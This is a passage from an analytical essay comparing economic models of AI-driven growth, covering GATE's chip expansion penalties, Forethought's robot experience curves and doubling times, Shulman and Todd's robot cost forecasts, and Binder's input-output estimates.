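Together, the ceiling and the low λ rule out an explosion in chip performance. Suppose better chips made the world so much richer that research spending rose in step with FLOP per dollar. Without a ceiling, hardware progress would speed up indefinitely, because an r above one means that extra spending outpaces the growing difficulty of research. With the default ceiling and an r of 5.2, growth would peak at 28.6% a year, barely above its starting rate, when chips were about 14 times better than today's, and then decline. Fast growth in computing power therefore has to come mainly from better software or from buying many more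 chips.

### The price of building quickly

Buying many more chips triggers the expansion penalty. Let s be the computing power that the world adds in a year, as a multiple of what it already has. Dividing the published cost formula by the cost without any friction gives

penalty = [(a_Q × s + 1)^χ − 1] / (χ × a_Q × s)

In the simplest case, χ = 2 and a_Q = 1 year, and the formula reduces to 1 + s/2. Adding as much computing power as already exists then costs 1.5 times the frictionless price, and adding three times the existing amount costs 2.5 times that price for every unit, including the first.

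Epoch AI chose much harsher values for chips.

| Computing power added in a year | χ = 2, a_Q = 1 | χ = 3, a_Q = 1 (mildest in range) | χ = 4, a_Q = 2 (default) | χ = 5, a_Q = 4 (harshest in range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × existing stock | 1.15 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 1 × existing stock | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 3 × existing stock | 2.5 | 7 | 100 | about 6,200 |

The first row is roughly the cost of keeping computing power constant. GATE assumes that 30% of computing power fails or wears out each year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average. At the default settings, replacing the losses costs 2.3 times the frictionless price.

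The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020. The projects took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent has no such source. Economists usually assume an exponent of two for ordinary capital, but Epoch AI argues that chips need a higher one because their supply chain depends on specialised lithography machines, chemicals and packaging that are hard to scale up. That argument supports an exponent above two but doesn't distinguish between three and five. If computing power doubles in a year and the timescale is two years, the penalty is 4.3 with an exponent of three and 24 with an exponent of five.

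With an exponent of four, spending has to rise about 16-fold to double a large yearly expansion. GATE starts with $200 billion of annual spending on chips and about 10^28 operations a year of computing power for running AI. If that is the whole initial stock, $200 billion would add 20 times that stock at the frictionless price, but only 1.3 times after the penalty. Raising spending 55-fold to $11 trillion, a tenth of world output, would add 4.3 times the initial stock.

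The penalty probably counts some costs twice. Epoch AI bases the frictionless price on what customers paid for an Nvidia H100, and that price already reflected the scarcity of chips in a fast-growing market.

GATE also measures expansion in operations, not chips. Suppose a factory produces the same number of chips each year, but a new design makes each one twice as fast. If the old output equalled 0.3 of the existing stock, the new output equals 0.6, and the penalty rises from 2.3 to 4.7. The same number of chips therefore costs twice as much, and the cost per operation is unchanged. The better design lowers that cost only later, once the stock has grown and the same output is a smaller fraction of it.

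This penalty differs from an experience curve in both its direction and how long it lasts. If the world doubles its computing power in one year, it pays ten times the frictionless price. If it adds the same absolute amount the following year, the penalty drops to 3.75 times, because the stock is now twice as large (ignoring chip failures). If it instead doubles its computing power every year for five years, the penalty stays at ten times, whereas five doublings of cumulative output on an experience curve with b = 1/3 would cut the unit cost by 69%.

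GATE's documentation misstates the loss in an example with quadratic adjustment costs and a one-year timescale. It says a firm that invests an amount equal to its existing capital stock loses around 70% of the money to those costs. By the published formula, the firm loses 27%, and the documentation's 70% is close to the 73% that becomes new capital.

### Factories and robots that never get cheaper

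Ordinary capital in GATE covers factories, buildings and machinery. Its adjustment cost uses the simple formula above, with an exponent of two and a default timescale of one year. This timescale has some empirical support, as one study of the British economy from 1970 to 2000 found values of roughly one to three years, although other estimates range from 0.1 to 10 depending on the data and formula.

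Nothing in the model offsets this cost, because productivity outside AI stays constant and a machine tool or a warehouse always takes the same share of resources to produce. Binder holds technology fixed to get a conservative estimate, whereas Epoch AI does so to keep its model solvable. If AI research also raised general productivity, growth could accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner's problem would become very hard to analyse. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out this effect might make its growth estimates too conservative.

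A rough example shows how much this assumption could matter. GATE starts with output of $110 trillion and an ordinary capital stock of $450 trillion. Suppose AI multiplies the effective workforce by ten. With labour's share at 0.65 in the production formula, output rises about 4.5-fold, to $490 trillion. If the planner put 30% of that into ordinary capital, the stock would grow by 22% a year after wear and adjustment costs. Without adjustment costs it would grow by 26%. If machinery and buildings had also become half as expensive to make, it would grow by 45%. In this example, halving the cost of capital goods adds several times as much growth as removing the adjustment cost.

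GATE does not model robots. The planner creates "digital workers" by allocating computing power to a task, and they can replace people in both physical and office jobs. The price of a digital worker therefore falls with the price of computing. The hardest tasks need about 10^24 operations a year, which takes $1 million of chips at the starting efficiency or $10 of chips at the physical maximum, before any penalty. Better software lowers the cost further. The announcement of *GATE* says that AI would in practice need extra equipment such as robots, and that ignoring this makes some predictions unrealistic.

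The two omissions have opposite effects on growth. Including robots would add the cost of bodies to the cost of chips, which slows growth, while including improving technology would make those bodies cheaper over time. GATE can't show which effect is larger, because AI makes physical work cheaper in the model only through a falling price for computation.

### How growth responds

In GATE, world output grows 6% to 60% a year while AI is automating the economy, which is 2 to 20 times its historical rate of 3%. Output would double in about 12 years at the low end and in just over one year at the high end. Spending on computing may pass 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI published the model. In the default run, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to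 do every task, so heavy early investment looks safe. Real investors don't know this, and GATE has an optional setting that makes the planner uncertain.

The planner spends so much because the gap to full automation is so wide. By default, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP, and AI that can do every task needs about 3 × 10^36. Letting AI think for longer covers 2.5 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude between them. Better software can add at most four more. The remaining 4.3, a factor of 20,000, must come from better chips, more chips, and a larger share of them devoted to training. Better chips alone could just about supply it, but only by approaching their physical limit, where progress nearly stops.

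Epoch AI reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But the GATE documentation lists those two returns among the most influential settings, along with the compute needed for full automation and the range over which automation happens. Both claims can hold if research returns mainly change how soon automation arrives and how much it costs. Epoch AI has published no figures for how much changing r, χ or a_Q affects growth, and the documentation describes a sensitivity analysis as future work. Its list of influential settings also differs from Davidson's ranking, which left out the return to hardware research.

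Another optional setting accounts for companies underinvesting in research because competitors share the benefits. By default, it divides effective research spending by eight. With λ at 0.14, this would slow hardware progress by only a quarter. λ would have to be much higher for underinvestment to have a large direct effect on chip prices.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought the model was too cautious. In *Comments from Ryan*, he praised how it represents AI earning money that then pays for new chip factories. But he objected that it seemed to ignore superhuman performance, including the possibility that very capable AI could build factories much faster or bypass the existing supply chain. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, it was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He spent about three hours on the review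 and skimmed some sections, so he may have missed details. For example, he wondered how the model handled diminishing software returns near physical limits, but the published equations do include a software ceiling.

His objection about factories is harder to answer, because χ and a_Q stay the same however capable AI becomes. Halving a_Q to one year, the bottom of the range, lowers the penalty for doubling computing power in a year from 10 to 3.75. If AI could cut the timescale to a month, the price would be only 13% above the frictionless price. Research in GATE has a similar gap. Money is its only input, so AI speeds up chip design only by making the world richer, not by doing the research better than people could.

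Users also have to separate the effects of their assumptions from errors in the calculation. The planner has five free choices each year for 160 years, so the software must find good values for 800 numbers. It starts with a guess and improves it in small steps, so it can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but isn't the best one. Greenblatt found one combination of settings for which the simulation never finished.

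Epoch AI built two checks into GATE. One compares the result with a much simpler plan, which should never do better. The other changes how the model values very high consumption and tests whether that produces a better plan. The paper singles out three settings for particular caution: how easily some tasks can substitute for others, households' aversion to risk, and the range of compute over which automation happens. Two of these help determine how much the planner wants to spend on chips, though none is a chip-cost setting.

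Epoch AI's earlier documentation suggests changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd, and the same test is useful for the cost assumptions. If growth changes sharply when r moves from 5.2 to 5.3, the solver is a more likely cause than the economics, because the higher r makes chips less than 1% better after a decade of 17% spending growth.

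## Robot costs that fall as more robots are built

In GATE, a digital worker costs only as much as the computing power it runs on. That cost excludes the machinery that would do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly this machinery could multiply, and how much faster it would do so if its cost fell as factories made more of it.

### From copying to accelerating growth

The argument begins with robots that can make more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar picture many kinds of machine spread across many factories, each making parts for other machines, so that the whole system can reproduce itself. They don't expect any single robot to build its own copy. Their "robots" therefore include every machine that does physical work. Many would be humanoid at first, because people designed today's equipment for human operators.

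They expect this stage to begin only after AI has automated most cognitive work, which is easier to automate because far more data exists on how people do it. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers through cameras and microphones. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms three times as productive and twice as many people in manual jobs. (Those multiply to 12, which they round to ten.)

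Halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate of the robot stock. The experience curve determines how many robots factories must make before the cost halves. Forethought has found no trustworthy data on this curve for robots, so it uses figures from other sectors. It concludes that the stock would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Suppose the robot stock initially doubles every year, and costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative output. The doubling time falls to six months once the stock has grown eightfold, and to three months once it has grown 64-fold. This calculation treats the stock as equal to cumulative output, which is nearly right while most robots are new. Once robots start wearing out, cumulative output exceeds the stock, so costs fall a little faster than in this calculation.

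### The figures behind "one to five doublings"

The middle column below contains the values Forethought chose. The last column converts them to learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industries | 1–10 | 50% to 7% |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 50% to 24% |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 29% to 7% |
| Other industries (mostly electrical) | 2–5 | 29% to 13% |
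| Aggregate economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agricultural sectors | 2–10 | 29% to 7% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The first four rows come from Nagy and colleagues (2013). The next three come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research spending instead of units produced. Forethought accepts this substitution because it assumes that robot research will double whenever the number of robots does, since twice as many robots would supply twice the data and twice the chances to experiment. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data.

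The range of one to five doublings leaves out the slow end of the rows for chemicals, energy and agriculture, which all extend to ten doublings, a learning rate of only 7%. Forethought also sets aside Moore's law as a famous outlier. A range covering every other row would run from one to ten.

Two estimates for robots themselves allow a rough check of Forethought's range. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, which halves them in about 1.4 years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. If cumulative output doubled equally fast, costs halved after about 2.7 doublings, near the middle of Forethought's range.

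This is weak evidence. The two estimates may not cover the same robots or the same years. Goldman Sachs had also previously forecast a fall of only 15% to 20% a year, which would have meant six to nine doublings. Denain and Rivière warn that the humanoid trend is probably anomalous, because it starts from a few hundred units and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

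### How quickly robots could double at the start

An experience curve describes only how growth speeds up, so the forecast also needs a starting growth rate. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Self-replicating robots would multiply much faster, and Forethought estimates their starting growth rate in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines.

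The first method divides a whole sector's capital by its yearly output, a rule of thumb for a single factory. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip but doesn't affect the ratio.) If manufacturers had put all of that value into new factories and machines, matching the existing stock would have taken 2.1 years, which Forethought rounds to two.

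If manufacturers put the new machines to work as soon as they were built, capital would grow at a continuously compounded 48% a year and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, growth would drop to 38% and doubling would take 1.8 years.

The $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers with ore, electricity and transport. A robot economy that supplied itself would have to reproduce those too, so the ratio for manufacturing alone is probably too favourable.

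Forethought makes its own adjustments to the estimate. Building complex factories often takes more than a year, and rushing the work may cost more. The estimate leaves out human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but robots would cost less than people and automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The resulting doubling time is "roughly 1 year or less".

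The final figure depends mostly on the last factor, the gain from AI management. Without it, the figure would stay between one and a half and two years. Forethought estimates this gain from today's productivity differences between workers and between firms. The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average in their firm, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Multiplying the two effects would give a sixfold improvement, which Forethought reduces because building new factories quickly is difficult.

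The second method estimates payback time, or how long a robot would take to earn the cost of building another. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that AI could make it twice as productive as an average worker, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 to make would earn the cost of another in five months. Forethought cites production costs of $30,000 to $150,000, which would give payback times of 1.5 to 7.5 months.

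(The appendix's summary table inverts this formula too. Taken literally, it would give 2.4 years.)

Five months is too short, because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory. If a factory lasts ten years, its construction cost is spread over ten years of robots. But if the number of robots doubles every year, most factories are new, and each must recover its cost from about one year of output. The charge per robot then rises roughly tenfold, or fivefold if the number of robots doubles every two years.

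The effect on the doubling time depends on how much of the $100,000 goes towards the factory, which Forethought doesn't estimate. The table gives the doubling time at which a robot's earnings just cover the higher cost.

| Share of today's robot cost that pays for the factory | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| 100% | 24 months |

Forethought's corrected estimate of one to two years covers nearly all of this range. Forethought then allows that the cost might halve once AI replaces the human planners and engineers whose salaries are part of the price, which would bring the estimate back to about a year or less.

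Another problem is that the method values a robot's work at human wages. The first robots could earn that much, but billions of robots would lower the price of physical work, so each would take longer to earn back its cost, even if factories built them as quickly as before. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

The note's main text gives a starting doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer figure comes straight after two reasons to expect a shorter one: people would help the first robots, and manufacturers could convert existing factories before they needed new ones. The appendix also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. The extrapolation uses one year, and starting from three would triple every later doubling time.

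According to more recent evidence from Denain and Rivière, a company in China can build a new factory in six to nine months at best and more often takes ten to twelve, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. American carmakers have converted existing plants in six to ten months. A one-year doubling time is therefore compatible with the fastest construction seen so far, but it leaves little time to design the factory, equip it and bring it up to full output.

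### What Shulman and Todd assume about robot prices

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who advised Davidson on his takeoff report, made a similar forecast two years before Forethought's note. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), he expects mass production, better designs and the replacement of human cognitive labour to cut the cost of an industrial robot tenfold or more, from about $50,000 to perhaps $5,000.

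Shulman's tenfold fall in cost can be compared with an experience curve, though he doesn't derive it from one. Manufacturers were making hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and he expects a converted car industry to make a billion. Going from 500,000 to a billion takes about 11 doublings. A tenfold fall over 11 doublings means costs halve every 3.3 doublings, which is close to the middle of Forethought's range.

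Shulman uses the saving differently. Like Forethought, he calculates that factory costs per robot would rise about tenfold if the whole industrial system had to double in a year. He estimates that the cheaper production methods would roughly offset that increase, so the number of robots could double in less than a year, and later in a matter of months. Forethought starts with today's technology and adds the fall in cost afterwards. A forecaster who started with Shulman's doubling time of a few months and then applied an experience curve from the first 100,000 robots would count much of the same saving twice.

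In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman gives a starting price of $50,000 to $100,000 per robot and says that payback could take well under a year once the industry has grown by several orders of magnitude. He cites solar panels, whose price fell from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1 now. He thinks another tenfold improvement is plausible, because plants and microbes show that physics allows much faster growth.

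Of the three, only Benjamin Todd states a learning rate for robots. His *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. Rates in other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 20%, a humanoid that costs $100,000 at an output of 10,000 a year would cost about $10,000 at ten million a year.

He expects the cost to fall further because a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car. A car also costs around $10,000 to make, so a humanoid's cost could eventually reach $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain difficult to make. At a 20% learning rate, getting from $10,000 to $2,000 would take another 7.2 doublings, or annual production of about 1.5 billion. That is close to the billion a year that he thinks buyers would want, so his two methods give compatible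 answers.

A learning rate of 20% means that costs halve every 3.1 doublings, almost the same as Forethought's middle value. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Todd told readers of his forum post *Once robots can do physical jobs...* that his estimates contained little new for anyone who had followed Shulman for years. Todd's range also extends to slower learning than Forethought's, with a low end of 5%, at which costs take 13.5 doublings to halve.

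Costs can fall along these curves only if manufacturers make the robots. Todd thinks converted car factories could produce a billion robots a year within five years, although he says it could take much longer. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kg in total. If half of that weight went into robots of 80 kg each, the industry could make about 840 million robots a year.

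Output would have to grow tenfold every year to get from Todd's starting point of 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. The fastest wartime or emergency expansion that Denain and Rivière collected was American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, which grew 4.65-fold a year. Their estimate for humanoids is far lower than Todd's. They think manufacturers could plausibly be making five to ten million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

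The tightest limit they find is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A humanoid uses 20 to 40 of them, and current reducer production could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. The weight of metal is therefore a poor guide to how quickly car factories could switch to making robots. Their estimate excludes help from AI managers and from the robots themselves, which Todd thinks could make expansion two to ten times faster than in the past.

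The slower path would still lower prices considerably. If manufacturers had built ten million humanoids, 100 times Forethought's starting figure, a $100,000 robot would cost about $22,000 if costs halve every three doublings of cumulative production and $40,000 if they halve every five. Demand for scarce parts could keep prices above these levels for a time. Working technology also doesn't guarantee rapid growth. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points out that Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still need years before most taxis are driverless.

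### Extrapolating to 100 trillion robots

Forethought extends the experience curve to the largest number of robots the Earth could support, assuming that energy sets the limit. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. At 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, 5% of that could power 10^14 humanoid robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive. Shulman's figure of 10,000 human-sized robots per person comes from nearly the same inputs.

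Growing from 100,000 robots to 10^14 takes nine tenfold increases. If halving cost takes n doublings of output, cutting cost tenfold takes n tenfold increases in output. If n is three, nine tenfold increases in output cut cost by a factor of 1,000 and make growth 1,000 times faster.

The table uses a starting doubling time of one year. The first row comes from the slow end of Forethought's sector table and is not one of its three cases. The last column assumes that robot makers have already learned from ten million similar machines, which is a reasonable order of magnitude if industrial robot arms count as similar.

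| Orders of magnitude of output per order of magnitude of speed | Speed-up from 10^5 to 10^14 robots | Final doubling time | Final doubling time from a base of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8-fold | 46 days | 73 days |
| 5 (Forethought's conservative case) | 63-fold | 6 days | 15 days |
| 3 (median case) | 1,000-fold | 9 hours | 41 hours |
| 1 (aggressive case) | 1 billion-fold | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |

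Nobody can build a factory in 0.03 seconds, so the aggressive case mainly shows that the formula stops making sense long before 10^14 robots. At higher learning rates, something other than the experience curve has to set the limit.

Forethought uses biological doubling times to estimate that the number of robots could plausibly double in days or weeks at the fastest. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and a single pair can become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks.

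This limit overrides the calculation in the median and aggressive cases, so the learning rate affects how soon robots would reach the maximum speed, but not the maximum itself. Only the conservative case and the slower one above it stay roughly within the biological range without the limit.

Flies and rats grow by eating food that other organisms produced, and nobody can load software into a fly's brain. They show that matter, including a small nervous system, can copy itself quickly, but not that a system able to make computer chips and steel could do the same. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms tend to double more slowly. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to limited food and the time needed for learning. Chickens bred for rapid growth and given unlimited food grow enormous in six weeks, and a trained AI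 can be copied, so each new one doesn't need years of teaching.

Some readers of the note made the opposite objection. One argued that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time, so a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could at least match biology. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill again discuss the case for weekly doubling times, along with limits from natural resources.

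Shortages of raw materials could also end the process early. At 80 kg each, 10^14 robots would weigh 8 trillion tonnes, equal by mass to about 60,000 years of today's car production. Forethought argues that shortages have never capped economic growth in the past, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved mining. It adds that the human body shows a capable machine can be made from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. A commenter replied that the prices of energy and raw materials would soar as soon as robot factories needed them in bulk. Forethought's historical precedent comes from an economy that took decades to double, so miners and engineers had much longer to respond than they would if the number of robots doubled every year.

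The extrapolation also applies a single experience curve to robots, factories, machines and infrastructure, so it doesn't account for Forethought's own caveat that slow progress in one of them could hold back the rest.

### Would a superintelligence learn faster?

The longest exchange in the online comments on the note was about the experience curve. One reader thought it should be steeper for a superintelligence, which could learn more from each experiment and so would need fewer doublings to halve the cost.

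One of the note's authors replied that the curve would shift but keep its slope. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, every robot would count as ten, so 10 billion robots would give the doubling time that human engineers would reach with 100 billion. At any given number of robots, a shift of that size makes growth about 2.2 times faster (the cube root of ten) with three doublings per halving, and 1.6 times faster with five.

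The author also argued that a permanently steeper curve would have strange consequences. Suppose people need three doublings of output to halve the cost and a superintelligence needs two. After a million-fold increase in output, the superintelligence will have cut costs as much as people would after a billion-fold increase. Its learning advantage per robot would have grown from nothing to a factor of 1,000 and would keep growing with output, which the author saw no reason to expect.

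The reader answered that skill can produce this pattern. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works the first time, whereas an ancient society might have needed a thousand failed attempts. The reader also thought it implausible that ten-year-olds running a robot company would reach Tesla's costs just by making ten times as many robots. The author agreed that the children's costs would probably stop falling much earlier, or that they might never make a working robot. Human engineers' costs could likewise stop falling at a level that a superintelligence would get below.

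The author eventually accepted that a superintelligence might find much better ways to organise research, as people did when they developed the scientific method. This might give it a 10,000-fold advantage per robot, arriving either all at once or gradually enough to look like a steeper experience curve. If costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative production, that advantage would make growth about 22 times faster. The author also expected the experience curve for any one technology to flatten as that technology approached its limits, until research produced a new one. The extrapolation could therefore underestimate or overestimate growth.

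### Solar power and the shortest possible doubling time

Another commenter argued that Forethought underestimated the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered factory. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to collect as much energy as was used to make it. The commenter argued that the factory couldn't copy itself faster than its panels' energy payback time, however cheap its robots became.

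Someone, apparently another reader, agreed in the same discussion that this applies to current panels but not to technology in general. Duckweed, a small floating plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in a couple of days, and fusion might eventually outperform solar power.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says the best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in under a year, and thin-film panels in sunny deserts do so in about eight months. If operators immediately used all the energy from each panel to make more panels, an eight-month payback time would allow a doubling time of 5.5 months, because the new panels would also start collecting energy. Rapid expansion lengthens the doubling time, since the builders must also supply the energy to construct new panel factories. With another tenfold improvement in panel technology, Shulman expects that energy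 production could double in about a month.

Solar power would therefore not slow Forethought's robots at first, because their one-year doubling time is longer than the shortest that good panels allow. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings of the stock, it would reach six months after the stock had grown eightfold and three months after it had grown 64-fold. By then the panels would have to take much less energy to make, or the robots would need another source of power.

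## Growth with no fall in cost: input-output models

Forethought's model starts with robots doubling in about one year, and growth speeds up as they get cheaper. Binder asks how fast an automated economy could grow if nothing got cheaper. He also counts the mines, power stations and roads that Forethought left out of its ratio for American manufacturing.

### Fixed recipes

Every five years, the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from which industries. Government statisticians turn the answers into input-output tables, which show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

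Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that industries hold. Binder treats all this as a set of fixed recipes, so aluminium smelters need twice the electricity, ore and plant to double their output. His technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, keeps 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables and adds two that make robots and run data centres. It also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power stations to $27 trillion of private capital, because factories depend on this infrastructure.

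The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Suppose every industry grows in step at rate g and households consume nothing. Then

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

x lists each industry's yearly output. Per dollar of that output, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D gives the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and K gives the capital it must hold. The equation means that everything the economy makes goes into current production, replacement or new capacity. The highest g that satisfies it is the von Neumann growth rate, and the matching x is the mix of industries that achieves that rate.

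A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. For each $1 of yearly output, machinery makers need machines worth $0.50 and use up $0.50 of materials, while materials producers need machines worth $1.50. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose machinery makers produce $100 million a year and materials producers $50 million. They hold machines worth $50 million and $75 million respectively, $125 million in total. Replacing worn-out machines takes $12.5 million of the new machines, which leaves $87.5 million to add to the stock. The economy therefore grows by 70% a year, continuously compounded, and doubles in almost exactly a year.

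The same stock of machines grows much more slowly if it is badly divided between industries. If machinery makers have $100 million of the machines and materials producers only $25 million, the materials producers can supply just $16.7 million of materials a year, enough to make $33.3 million of new machinery. After subtracting wear, the total stock grows by only 17% that year. Most of the machinery makers' equipment stands idle until the materials industry has expanded.

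### About one doubling a year

In Binder's full calculation, the growth rate depends on how many hours a week factories run and how much robots and chips cost. The table gives continuously compounded rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How hard factories work | Free robots and chips | Central cost estimate | Ten times the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 61% (1.1 years) | 56% (1.2 years) | 33% (2.1 years) |
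| At full capacity within existing shifts | 77% (0.90 years) | 72% (0.97 years) | 42% (1.7 years) |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 85% (0.81 years) | 79% (0.88 years) | 46% (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 138% (0.50 years) | 126% (0.55 years) | 69% (1.0 years) |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows, because robots could maintain machines faster than human crews, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would wear out. The central estimate gives about the same starting doubling time as Forethought's, although Binder includes the whole supply chain and leaves out gains from better management.

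An economy growing this fast would look very different from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Other rich countries have similar potential. Using coarser data with 45 industries, Binder gets growth rates between 39% for Germany and 68% for France, with the United States at 54%. (He sets aside higher figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.)

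The calculation is less detailed than its 398 industries suggest, because Binder has the ratio of capital to output for only about 70 broad industries and applies each broad industry's ratio to all the detailed industries within it. A chip factory, for example, gets the average for the broader electronics industry. The capital-to-output ratio largely determines the growth rate.

### What cheaper robots would add

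The central estimate assumes a $30,000 robot body that works round the clock and replaces about four people, each of whom costs $70,000 a year. It also assumes that firms rent computing power for every automated worker, at a rate based on one $425,000 AI server replacing about 130 people.

Binder's technical tables show that a tenfold increase in these costs matters more than his article suggests. With factories running round the clock, the increase cuts growth from 79% to 46% a year. That drop looks small only because both rates are far above the economy's growth today.

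Robots would make up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5%. They are a larger share of the cost of expanding, because much of the output in the tables is materials and parts that other industries use up. Making them free raises growth from 79% to 85%, which implies that they add about 8% to that cost. At ten times the price they would add about 80%, which would cut growth by roughly 40%.

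The doubling time rises by about 0.07 years for each extra multiple of the central cost, so once robots cost $30,000, further price cuts shorten it very little. Even if an experience curve drove the price of robots and chips to zero, the economy would double less than four weeks sooner.

Learning matters much more before robots reach $30,000. Binder says a humanoid now costs in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because production volumes are low. His $30,000 figure assumes mass production, so the fixed-technology model already includes the largest saving that an experience curve would predict for robots. If costs halve every three doublings of cumulative output, going from $300,000 to $30,000 takes a 1,000-fold increase in that output. From Forethought's base of 100,000 robots, cumulative output would have to reach 100 million. At 20 million, a robot would still cost about $51,000.

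Today's prices are far from Binder's. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and on past price trends that share would take 40 years to reach 10%. Binder would expect much faster change because he assumes AI that can control cheap, general-purpose hardware as well as a person could. The study still shows how much his $30,000 figure depends on this assumption and on mass production.

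The cost of computing is even less certain. Binder uses an estimate that 10^15 operations per second would match a human brain, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold test covers only part of it. Replying to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepted that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected the cost of running AI to fall before long. Falling chip costs therefore make little difference to the result at his central estimate, but they could matter a lot if the first capable AI needs much more computation.

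### Construction delays, energy and consumption

Construction delays are expensive when the economy is growing fast. At 60% growth a year, a building that sits unfinished for six months costs as much as 1.35 buildings that are ready immediately. Binder assumes that materials wait about half the construction time on average, because builders commit them gradually. If the average wait is six months for structures and one month for equipment, and if mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital as now, growth falls from 79% to 59% a year. Output then doubles in 1.2 years if factories run round the clock, or in 1.5 years at today's hours.

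Scarce metals would slow growth only slightly. Copper and nickel mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first few doublings, but this would lower the growth rate by about two percentage points. Oil and gas would have a much larger effect. If extracting them took five times as much capital, growth would drop to 58%, and at ten times, to 41%. Binder expects the economy to exhaust cheap oil after growing severalfold.

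He therefore also calculates growth for an economy that has stopped using fossil fuels. Costs fall over time only in this part of the analysis, because it uses cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. In each row of the table, a single technology supplies all electricity and factories run round the clock.

| Power source | Growth at 2023 costs | Growth at projected 2030 costs | Growth at projected 2035 costs |
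|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 61% | 68% | 74% |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Wind | 57% | 65% | 67% |
| Nuclear | 48% | 50% | 51% |

At 2023 costs, solar power with batteries gives a doubling time of 1.9 years, so Binder's article says an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More storage would slow growth further.

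The projected fall in the cost of solar panels and batteries between 2023 and 2035 raises growth by about a third, while making robots and chips free raises it by only 8%. Cheaper power equipment has the larger effect because every industry uses electricity and generating it takes a lot of capital.

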